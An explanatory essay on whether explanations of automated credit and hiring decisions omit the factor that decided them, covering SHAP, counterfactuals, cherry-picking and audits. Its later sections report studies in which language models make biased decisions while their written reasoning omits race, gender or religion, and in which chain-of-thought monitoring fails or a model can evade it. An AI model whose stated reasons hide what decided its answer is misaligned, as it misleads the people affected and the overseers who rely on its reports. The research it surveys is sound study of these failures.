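Real models have more inputs than this one, and lenders list only some of them when they explain a decision. Suppose the lender adds two inputs to the formula. A recent application for another loan lowers the score by 5 points, and 20% of people have made one. Having no savings account lowers it by 4 points, and 25% of people have none. Both are true of the applicant, so her score falls to 31.

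Suppose too that the lender's database describes each postcode in ten columns, such as the local default rate and the average rent. Each column is 1 in the listed postcodes and 0 elsewhere. Each 1 takes off 3 points, so together the columns take off the same 30 points as before. The SHAP value of each column is −3 × (1 − 0.2) = −2.4.

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Card balances | −9 |
| Credit history | −7.5 |
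| Recent loan application | −4 |
| No savings account | −3 |
| Each of the ten postcode columns | −2.4 |

If the lender sends her the top four reasons, none of them concerns her postcode. Yet a different postcode would raise her score from 31 to 61, enough for the loan. The postcode is one item of information about her, but the database stores it in ten columns, which would all change at once. Software that changed one column at a time would also miss the postcode's effect, because each change adds only 3 points.

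Adding the columns together would put the postcode first, at −24. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) do this for race, which databases often store with a separate column for each category, in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. For one person in a US census dataset, they also found that grouping ages into 12 ranges, without changing the model, moved age from the most important input to the fifth. In tests across the dataset, grouping moved age by as many as 20 places for some people, but they retrained the model each time, so some of the difference probably reflects a real change in how the model used age.

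### Proxies and broad labels

The postcode may itself be a proxy for another factor, such as ethnicity. Suppose half of the lender's ethnic minority applicants live in listed postcodes, compared with 10% of its other applicants. The two groups have the same mix of incomes, credit histories and card balances. The lender refuses 85% of applicants from the listed postcodes and 10% of those from elsewhere. It therefore refuses 47.5% of the minority applicants and 17.5% of the others.

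The formula has no input for ethnicity, so changing the applicant's recorded ethnicity would leave her score at 40. By the definition used here, ethnicity isn't a decisive factor, and a complete explanation doesn't have to mention it. But a complete explanation would mention her postcode, which might lead her or a lawyer to ask who lives in the listed areas. If the lender leaves out the postcode, she loses the only clue the explanation could have given her.

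Correlated inputs can also lead an explanation to credit a factor the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly describe a removals company whose model recommends every man and no women. The model doesn't use lifting ability, but in the company's data all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with data from people who share the known ones. The average recommendation score is 0.9, because 90% of applicants are men. Learning that an applicant is a man raises the expected score to 1, but so does learning that he is a good lifter, because that implies he is a man. The method therefore splits the 0.1 increase equally, crediting each input with 0.05.

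A letter that gave his lifting ability as a reason for the offer would correctly describe the pattern in the data but not how the model works. Other versions of SHAP, which ignore the correlation, attribute the whole 0.10 to sex. So whether an attribution is true depends on whether it is meant to describe the model or the data.

Lenders also have to describe a model's variables in words applicants will understand. Suppose a lender groups postcode, home ownership and length of residence as "residential information" and gives that as a reason. The label covers the decisive factor, but the applicant would probably guess that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant whose letter gives "length of employment" as a reason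 can't tell whether the lender wanted a longer or shorter time.

Every label groups some things together, so it is hard to say exactly when one becomes too broad. A reasonable test is whether the recipient could tell from the label which fact about her to dispute, as she could from "postcode" but not from "residential information".

### How much do the methods disagree?

The loan examples were built to show that omissions are possible, and experiments on standard datasets suggest that lenders would have plenty of opportunities to make them. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to capital gains. On a German credit-risk dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals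 for each individual.

Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual programs on one refused application from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only his bank account, and a third changed all 14 inputs, including sex and age. By the definition used here, the investments and the bank account were both decisive factors, so each of the two short explanations named one and left out the other. This happened because the programs stopped at different answers, not because anyone tried to hide a factor.

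The choice of model also affects the explanation. On the German data, Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model with similar accuracy, 76% and 74%. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other, even when both made the same decision about the person. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets and concludes that when models make the same predictions, their explanations disagree mainly because the models are of different types.

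Bordt and colleagues infer that a decision-maker in an adversarial setting can nearly always find an explanation that suits it, without tampering with anything. They add that nobody can show such an explanation to be wrong. The experiments support the first claim well, although the datasets are smaller and older than those a large bank uses. The second claim is too strong, because once the model is fixed, anyone who can run it can check whether an explanation leaves out a decisive factor.

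Another of their experiments shows why the model has to be specified before asking whether an explanation omits the decisive factor. On a dataset about breast tumours, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none, although its error rate was similarly low. The linear model's decisions therefore had decisive factors that an explanation could omit, while the random forest's did not. A lender choosing between two equally accurate models may unknowingly determine whether its decisions about customers have decisive factors.

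### A definition of cherry-picking

Critics of explanation methods had often warned about cherry-picking without defining it. Hinns and colleagues supplied a definition for counterfactuals in January 2026. It starts from everything the decision-maker could have produced for a person x:

E(x) = { A(f, x) : f is a model it considered, A is a method it considered }

If a method involves randomness, each random seed (the number that determines the random choices) counts as a separate method. A utility function u(x, e) then scores each explanation e in this set by some stated standard, such as how few inputs it changes. The scores put the explanations in order, with a fixed rule for ties, and

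e is cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1.

An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the agreed standard. Suppose the lender has said that it prefers explanations that change the fewest inputs. An explanation that changes only the postcode ranks first. One that changes both credit history and card balances ranks lower, so a lender that reports it instead has cherry-picked.

Which explanation counts as best depends heavily on the standard. Hinns and colleagues describe a lender that has refused a woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five possible counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes would alter her gender and her income. The lender wants to avoid mentioning gender, so it looks through the list and then announces that it prefers the counterfactual with the smallest straight-line distance from her actual data, with every input on a common scale. By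 that standard, the best counterfactual is a slightly higher income, a permanent job and one more year of age, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both standards are respectable, and the lender's explanation is the best available by the one it announced. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

Cherry-picking and omission overlap, but either can occur without the other. A lender that adopted straight-line distance years ago, for sound technical reasons, would not be cherry-picking if it sent the applicant the advice about credit history and card balances, even though that advice omits her postcode. If the lender departed from its own standard to tell her about the postcode, it would be cherry-picking, even though the explanation would be complete. The definition can be used to identify a decision-maker that breaks its own rules, which matters for assigning blame, but not rules that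 leave out what the recipient needed.

### Why would a decision-maker choose badly?

Goethals and colleagues sort the possible motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. A lender with a list of postcodes would most obviously want to avoid liability. They also describe a subtler form of discrimination, in which a company gives easy advice to applicants it likes and discouraging advice to those it doesn't. It might tell one person to ask for a slightly smaller loan and another, with a similar application, to double his income. Both explanations could be true, and the model might treat the two groups identically, so a test of the model alone would not detect the discrimination.

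A lender's financial interest can influence which question its explanation answers. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-rate loan without telling her how to qualify for a cheaper one, and she might never learn that the cheaper one existed.

Some selective explanations have no selfish motive. Goethals and colleagues mention providers who might avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision for everyone else. Factors are probably left out more often because a busy employee accepts the software's default settings than because someone wants to hide them, though the applicant receives the same letter in both cases.

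### When does selection become omission?

Lenders can answer much of this by pointing out that selection is unavoidable and that a good selection helps the reader. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) credits counterfactuals with focusing people's attention on the few changes that would achieve their goals. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask for an explanation already have a different outcome in mind, and that they may prefer not to hear about inputs they can't change. An applicant who wants a loan next year probably has more use for one sentence about her credit history and card balances than for a full list of SHAP values.

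Explanations that are faithful to the model can also be unusable. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studies explanations of how software identifies fake reviews, says that faithful explanations can seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while more natural ones may have little to do with what the model did.

But the lender in the loan example doesn't face that dilemma. It could write: "You would have been approved at an address outside our listed postcodes. At your present address, you would need both a longer credit history and lower card balances." These two sentences give her the same advice as the original letter and also name her postcode. Leaving the postcode out makes the original letter an omission rather than a selection.

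Choosing which factors to report is harder when an applicant has dozens of decisive ones, since no letter could usefully list them all. The lender could still select honestly by telling her that there were others and how it chose the ones in the letter. She would then know that the explanation was incomplete and could ask for the rest. Similarly, an attribution that compares her only with her neighbours is much less misleading if the lender tells her so.

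The remark in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* about relying on the listener's false beliefs suggests another way to recognise an omission. The applicant presumably believes that lenders judge people on their own finances, so the letter about her credit history and card balances looks complete to her. It would stop looking complete once she heard about the list of postcodes. If the lender had left out only how many points she lost for her card balances, learning the number would not change her view of the refusal.

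## Do reasons written by language models name what decided the case?

In the examples so far, an explanation method produced numbers or rules, and someone at the lender turned them into a letter. A language model can now write that letter. It can also read a loan application, a CV or a claim for benefits, make the decision itself and state the reasons. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that recruitment companies already use language models to screen candidates.

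### Writing up another model's decision

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a paper on credit models, distinguishes between a language model that restates attributions it is given and one that must infer the ranking of reasons itself. It favours keeping formal attribution methods as the main basis for accountability.

A language model that restates attributions can also leave out the decisive factor. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the data of people who had received an unfavourable prediction about credit, work or education. The instructions listed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values and asked for a readable explanation. One model wrote to a German loan applicant that the requested term of 48 months was much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved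 applicants. This is far easier to understand than a SHAP value, but if the decisive factor ranks fifth, the model has no instruction to explain it.

The language models also introduced differences between social groups, so two applicants with equally good SHAP explanations could still receive unequal letters. Some models made plausible but false statements, and the data values that triggered these errors were more common in some groups than in others. Using a more accurate model removed this difference. When the instructions disclosed attributes such as sex or race, groups that have historically faced discrimination tended to get less explanation or a more negative one. Withholding the attributes removed most of that difference.

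*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that a fluent credit explanation with no basis in the data is more persuasive than the correct one. That may be too strong as a general rule, but an applicant sees only the lender's letter, and she has no reason to doubt it if it is well written.

### Why the text is not a record of the calculation

The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision itself, because there may be no separate attribution to compare its reasons with. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. No step in this process copies the cause of the decision into the explanation. If the words "high card balances" appear in a refusal, they may have been likely because the balances drove the decision, or only because credit refusals usually mention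 such things.

It also matters when the model writes its reasons. If it writes "refused" first and justifies the refusal afterwards, the justification can't have caused the decision. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer then depends partly on the reasoning text, so the reasoning can affect the decision. It doesn't always, because refusal may already be the most likely answer once the model has read the file, and the reasoning then only leads up to that answer.

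*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists this as one of three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. In the second, the model needs the extra calculation that comes with writing more text, but the words don't reflect that calculation. In the third, the wording encodes information that an ordinary reader would not notice.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons may change the decision. Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect in hiring. When the instructions described a real company and asked only for yes or no, three leading models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates that differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.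 An employer that takes a yes or no first and asks for reasons later may get reasoning that would have led to a different answer.

### Changing one input

Researchers usually can't tell what caused a language model's decision from its internal calculations, so they test the reasons it gives. They change one input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that input.

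The simplest tests use hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes adding a line before a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", completed with an answer the model had not chosen without the hint. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that the faithfulness of models' explanations depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, then tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

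*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", but it doesn't help a refused applicant much. She needs to know which input made the difference, even if the rest of the reasoning was accurate.

Language models also raise a difficulty that the loan formula doesn't, because they can give different answers to the same question. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, deal with this by running each case many times with and without the input. Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant in 90% of runs with her real postcode and in 40% with an unlisted one. The smallest share of her refusals that the postcode can account for is

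R = (0.90 − 0.40) / 0.90 = 56%.

If the written reasons mention the postcode in only 5% of the refusals, at least half of the refusals depended on the postcode but had written reasons that left it out. This assumes that her other data would not lead to refusal more often in the first set of runs than in the second.

Such an experiment yields only a rate, and Bürger and colleagues stress that it can't establish whether the input influenced any single answer. The applicant therefore can't learn from it why she was refused. A lender could reduce the problem by making the model always choose the most likely token. The lender would then get nearly the same answer every time, and could again check whether a different postcode would have reversed it.

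### Job and loan applications

Karvonen and Marks gave language models real CVs, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender. Every set of instructions warned against discrimination. The warnings worked in simple tests, but with realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. They searched the models' justifications by keyword and with another language model, and found no mention of race or gender.

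The study looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model from Anthropic. Its decision changed for 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases. A few of the changes may have been random, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 percentage points in interview rates.

A tester who does this has to guess in advance which inputs matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing:

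1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
2. It rewrites many applications in two versions, one with more of a factor and one with less.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The software reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

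The tests covered seven models and three tasks, including 2,500 invented loan applications. Five models approved women slightly more often than men without citing gender. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in formal language by 3 to 4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

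Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. The refusal would look normal to the applicant, since the debt was real and lenders do worry about debt. The applicant would have to compare both versions to see that something else made the difference.

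Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model instructed to favour certain applicants. The method found 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and it never reported one that the model stated openly in its reasoning. It can't find a factor that nobody suggests, and the rewritten applications may differ in more ways than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for that second reason. A factor that the reasoning leaves out may also be legitimate.

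The count is generous to the models in one respect, because a factor counts as cited even if the reasoning describes it as unimportant. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned demographic details far more than the other models did, but in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An applicant who read that about a factor that had decided her case would be worse off than if she had read nothing.

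### Instructions to ignore irrelevant details

A careful employer might tell a language model to consider only qualifications. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested such instructions on seven reasoning models. They added an irrelevant detail to each task and kept the cases where it changed the result. They then told another language model what the detail was and had it check the reasoning for the detail's influence.

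| Task | Influence found, no extra instruction | Influence found, with an instruction to focus on relevant matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rating job candidates | 46% | 9% |
| Medical triage | 42% | 5% |
| Rating creative writing | 54% | 14% |
| Grading essays | 83% | 69% |
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 5% |
| Choosing software for a programming task | 93% | 57% |

For everyday choices, the instruction made the detail's influence harder to find mostly by removing the detail from the reasoning. The detail still changed the answer almost as often. The figures for job candidates are less directly comparable, because the instruction also changed which details had a measurable effect.

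The figures in the first column vary widely, so they don't show that written reasoning is generally worthless. The models nearly always revealed why they had switched to different software, perhaps because a programmer's objection to a library is a normal thing to discuss when choosing one, unlike a candidate's irrelevant personal details when rating a CV.

### When written reasons are informative

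The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Other language models therefore predicted how a model would answer after one or two details of a case changed, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is

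gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors (raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would remove a third). A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that explanations draw on something about the model that an outsider can't see, and aren't just plausible stories about the case.

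Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. But in data on people's incomes, changing someone's sex, race or age was no more likely than other changes to expose a misleading explanation, while changing their education was more likely to do so. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect difficulty in putting the reasoning into words, not an attempt to hide social bias.

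This result is compatible with the hiring and loan studies, because an explanation can improve predictions and still be incomplete. The lender's letter about credit history and card balances would help someone predict that the applicant would get the loan if she fixed both. It would also lead them to wrongly predict that a different address would make no difference.

The reliability of written reasoning also depends on the task. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning becomes a reliable guide when a model needs it to reach the answer. Duzan and Stickland found partial support for this. They replaced a direct remark about a company with facts that the model had to connect, for example that an airline used a contractor and that the contractor had withheld overtime pay. Among the everyday choices they could rewrite this way, the influence was detectable in 51% of influenced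 answers, up from 12%.

Bürger and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can omit a factor that influenced the answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. They gave small and medium-sized models difficult medical diagnoses and examined cases that a model almost never answered correctly without reasoning first. In one model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers to thyroid cases, but the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. They suggest that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a problem while another input affects the answer without having to be written out. They expect the reasoning to become reliable only when the model has to work through that particular input at length.

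A language model's stated reasons are usually less likely to name what decided a loan or hiring case than a difficult diagnosis, because the model can answer yes or no to a CV without writing anything first. Training models to reason does not reliably fix this. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than others, but only on one kind of hint. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a similar non-reasoning model on loan applications, both had the same number of unmentioned biases.

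### The newest models

The models in these loan and hiring tests now have successors. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the three leading American developers had disclosed about the newer models by October 2026 and found that none publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's own audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative but harder to monitor than before.

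OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model could complete many more tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence that the model can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so, unlike a model writing an ordinary refusal letter. The model's ability to work without written reasoning matters more for applicants. Such reasoning is most likely to be informative when a model needs it to complete the task, so if models need it for fewer tasks, fewer decisions will meet that condition.

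### Omission without intent, and what the lender then knows

These omissions can occur without anyone trying to hide anything. The lender may ask for a short letter, and the language model may give the reasons such letters usually contain, without mentioning that the postcode influenced the decision. The lender may even have told the model to ignore addresses because it wanted to be fair. If the model stops mentioning addresses but still uses them in its decisions, its letters will appear to confirm that the instruction worked.

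The published tests show that a factor's absence from the written reasons is weak evidence that it played no part. A lender that has read them still doesn't know whether its own system has this problem, or with which inputs. If it runs the test on its own applications and gets figures like those in the postcode example, it learns that at least half of its refusals in such cases depend on the postcode even though the written reasons don't mention it. It can't tell from the rate alone which refusals these are.

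The lender could often find out more about a particular applicant's case by rerunning her file several times with only the postcode changed. This costs very little compared with a loan. Once the lender has seen the overall figures, its ignorance about her case is partly its own choice, whether or not the law would accept that ignorance as an excuse.

Employers have their own reasons to run such tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let class-action claims of discrimination proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. But the results can go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations of models. An employer that switches to a newer model would have to test again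 before relying on the reasons the new model gives.

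## Can anyone outside detect the omission?

A lender can find a missing factor by rerunning an application with one input changed, but the applicant can't. Which omissions outsiders can detect depends on their access. An applicant may have only her own letter, or she may be able to compare it with other people's. An auditor, such as a consumer group, might have permission to submit test applications to the model. An authority might have the power to inspect the model and the lender's records.

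### One applicant with one letter

Suppose the lender writes: "You would have been approved with a longer credit history and lower card balances. Neither change would have been enough alone." Another lender, with the same threshold of 60, might use the formula

Score = 100 − 45H − 45B

which ignores postcodes. It would give the applicant a score of 10, or 55 after either change and 100 after both. This lender would refuse her too, and could truthfully send her the same letter. She can't tell from the letter which formula her own lender uses, so she can't tell whether her address mattered.

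Günther and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general test of how much an explanation adds to the decision itself. Let F be the set of models that, as far as the recipient knows, the lender might be using. Let f be the real model and x the recipient. Then

F₁ = the models in F that give x the same result as f

F₂ = the models in F₁ for which the explanation she received would also be correct

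We pick n other people at random and list every pattern of results that some model in F₁ could produce for them. The explanation is **informative** if, for large enough n, there is some chance that F₂ can't produce all those patterns. It is uninformative if F₂ can practically always produce them all, however large n is. The recipient then knows no more about how the model treats those people than she knew from her refusal alone.

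Whether an explanation passes depends on how complicated the model might be. The table includes gradients, which are the rates at which the score changes with each input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a cap on the gradient | A function whose gradient is capped and can't change quickly |
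| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | A decision tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

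The negative results have a common cause, which is that each explanation reveals too little about how the model treats other people. A weak counterfactual reveals the decision for one exact combination of inputs, and a complicated enough model could treat everybody else in any way. SHAP values draw on more of the model, but they depend only on its average result and on its results for people who share at least one exact value with the recipient. If inputs such as income can take any value, a random stranger almost never shares one exactly. A deep enough tree could therefore decide about any list of strangers in any way and still give the recipient the same SHAP values.

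Strong counterfactuals and perfect anchors are exceptions because they describe a whole region. If the closest change that would reverse a decision is a certain distance from the recipient's case, everyone within that distance gets the same decision as the recipient. But recipients usually get weak counterfactuals, so this exception rarely helps in practice.

Günther and colleagues illustrate the difference with one counterfactual that is correct for two models. In a shallow tree, people close to the counterfactual also get the better result. In a random forest, the result changes back after a very small step away from it. Someone who followed the advice but slightly missed the counterfactual would still get the better result from the tree but might not from the forest.

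These results hold even when lenders are honest and explanations are computed exactly. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 endpoints, so once a recipient knows her own result, the tree can still fit any results for 1,023 other suitably placed people. A counterfactual fixes the result at one more endpoint and reduces this number to 1,022. The standard for an informative explanation is low enough that this reduction meets it, though no applicant would notice the difference.

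An explanation can be informative and still incomplete. If the applicant knew that her lender added up points for four yes-or-no inputs, the letter would rule out many formulas, but neither of the formulas above. To detect the omission from one letter, she would need to know so much about the model that she would hardly need the letter.

### Applicants who compare letters

Suppose the lender never mentions postcodes. A man in an unlisted postcode has a low income, a short credit history and high card balances. He scores 50, and the lender truthfully tells him that he would have got the loan with a higher income. With that income, his finances would match the applicant's exactly, yet the lender refused her. If income, credit history and card balances are all that the lender records about people's finances, anyone who compares their two letters can prove that the lender used something neither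 letter mentions.

She would probably find such a man easily. In the population used for most of the examples, 32% of refused applicants match his description, so there is a 98% chance that ten other refused applicants chosen at random would include at least one. The lender couldn't easily avoid the contradiction by giving him different advice. If it told him to lower his card balances, it would imply that people with a low income and a short credit history can get the loan. Yet it refuses people in listed postcodes who have a short credit history and no other financial problem.

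Comparing letters works here because everyone knows what sort of model it is. Hinns and colleagues make the same point about simple models in general. They imagine a rule that accepts one sex only above an income of 50,000 and the other only below it. No scorecard that adds points for income and sex can produce this pattern, so a lender that claimed to use one but sent out explanations showing the pattern would contradict itself.

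If the model is complicated, the lender can easily explain most apparent contradictions by saying that the two people differed in some other way. His target income might be €100 higher than hers, or one of several hundred other inputs might differ. With 20 more yes-or-no inputs, each splitting people evenly and independently, only about one person in a million would match her on all of them. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided the rules don't overlap). But these results cover only what a recipient could conclude with certainty, and leave open whether a large collection of letters could make some models very unlikely.

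Zhou and Joachims, in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested both single and pooled explanations on records from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether people awaiting trial in Florida will reoffend. The explanations were simple statistical statements, such as that people with a certain charge and number of past convictions reoffended significantly more often than others. They were true of past records and never mentioned race, sex or age. But they were not necessarily true of the model, so they explain its decisions more loosely than the lender's letter does.

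Using at most two facts about each person, Zhou and Joachims could justify 91% of the 1,235 decisions they tested. For 68% of the people, they could have justified either decision. They also tried a model that ranked people by race alone, and could still justify 88% of its decisions without mentioning race. A person who received one of these justifications could check it against public records and find it correct.

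When people pool their explanations, conflicts start to appear. Zhou and Joachims measured these conflicts with "sufficiency". For each justification, they found everyone else it fitted and calculated the share who received the same decision, then averaged the shares. The average was 67% for the real COMPAS decisions, 61% for the model based on race and 66% for an imaginary model that predicted perfectly. Any short reason has exceptions, so a low figure could mean dishonesty or just brevity, and they found no natural threshold between the two.

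A more promising test was to add a suspected factor to the permitted reasons. Adding race raised sufficiency from 62% to 92% for the model based on race, but only from 67% to 69% for the COMPAS decisions. Applicants who suspect that their lender uses postcodes could do something similar. The lender refuses 60% of people who have a short credit history and high card balances, but 85% of people in the listed postcodes, so the postcode accounts for the refusals better than the official reasons.

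Zhou and Joachims point out that this test needs people's data and the decisions about them, but no explanations. It also needs people who got the loan, and they have little reason to join a group of dissatisfied applicants. Anyone who differs from a refused applicant only in a decisive factor was, by definition, approved, so a group of only refused applicants can't contain that person. The group can sometimes infer that such a person exists from a letter like the one about a higher income.

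### How many cases would a group need?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data a group of users, or an auditor working only from their cases, would need to check whether explanations fit the model. They treat an explanation as a region around one person plus a simple rule meant to describe the model there. For an anchor, the region includes everyone who satisfies the anchor's conditions, and the rule is that they all get the same decision.

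They define three quantities:

- the local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision;
- the explainability loss is the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ, a tolerance that the auditor chooses;
- the locality λ is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses.

The auditor sees n random people with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate the explainability loss. The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few, there is always some combination of model and explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. In the other direction, they give a method that succeeds with about

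1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the error the auditor accepts in the tolerance and ε₂ the error in the final estimate.

The result depends on λ because an auditor can test a rule only on people it covers. A rule about short credit histories and high card balances covers 20% of applicants, so 100 pooled cases would include about 20 that test it. If a rule covers one person in a million, a million cases would include only about one that tests it.

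Explanations become this narrow when a model has many inputs, because a simple rule may fit a complicated model only very close to one person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which people lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts those on the inner and outer spheres and refuses those on the middle one. They consider a ball-shaped region around someone on the outer sphere and a rule that splits the region with a flat boundary. Either the rule is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in 27 for four inputs and about one in 1.2 billion for 20.

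They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such a model's explanations are trustworthy, though they accept that anchors can be practical to check on data with few inputs. The result doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify a region or a rule.

A successful check could also miss the omission. If the auditor sets γ at 10%, the rule about credit history and card balances fails in the original population, where it is wrong for 40% of the people it covers. It passes in the variant where it holds for 95% of cases, because its local loss is only 5%. The rule describes the applicant's case correctly there but still leaves out her postcode.

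### An auditor who can run the model

An auditor with access to the model can invent a counterpart to the applicant instead of searching for a real one. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how an auditor can find out whether a hidden model reacts to a particular input. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in that input and looks for a pair that gets two different decisions. If a share ε of all possible pairs would get different decisions, about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) random pairs are enough to find one with probability 1 − δ.

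In the loan model, changing the postcode reverses the decision for 75% of applicants, so an auditor who tests five random pairs has only about a 0.1% chance of missing the effect. If the decision changed in only one pair in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. That is still far fewer than a group of applicants might have to collect, and the method works for any type of model.

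Random pairs show whether the postcode ever matters. To find out whether it decided the applicant's case, the auditor needs her file and one run of the model for each alternative value of each input. That means four extra runs for the loan model and perhaps a few thousand for a model with several hundred inputs, which is usually trivial to compute. The main difficulty is knowing which inputs belong together, such as ten database columns that store a single postcode.

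Honest explanations can speed up an audit. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance changes every input in proportion to its weight. If the inputs can take any value, one such counterfactual therefore shows whether the model uses a given input. Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees whose explanations listed the steps leading to each decision. On credit card default data, their method needed 54 queries on average to detect that a 1,030-node tree used sex as an input, compared with 905 for random pairs.

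If the explanations might be false, checking them can take more work than ignoring them. The number of samples needed to verify an anchor's stated precision grows with the square of the accuracy required, while the number of test pairs needed grows only in proportion to that accuracy. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing pairs directly when the company is likely to lie.

An auditor that relies on a standard explanation method is less protected against such omissions, because a lender can build a model that hides the decisive factor from these methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the inputs it ranks highest predict the model's decisions about similar real people. In all ten of the paper's tests, the explanation that named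 the true factor scored higher than the misleading ones.

Each of those models based its decisions on a single protected input such as race, which makes the true factor unusually easy to recognise. The applicant's case is harder because most people who share her short credit history and high card balances were refused. Those two inputs therefore correctly predict her refusal, and AXE would count the lender's letter as a success.

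### A surrogate in place of the model

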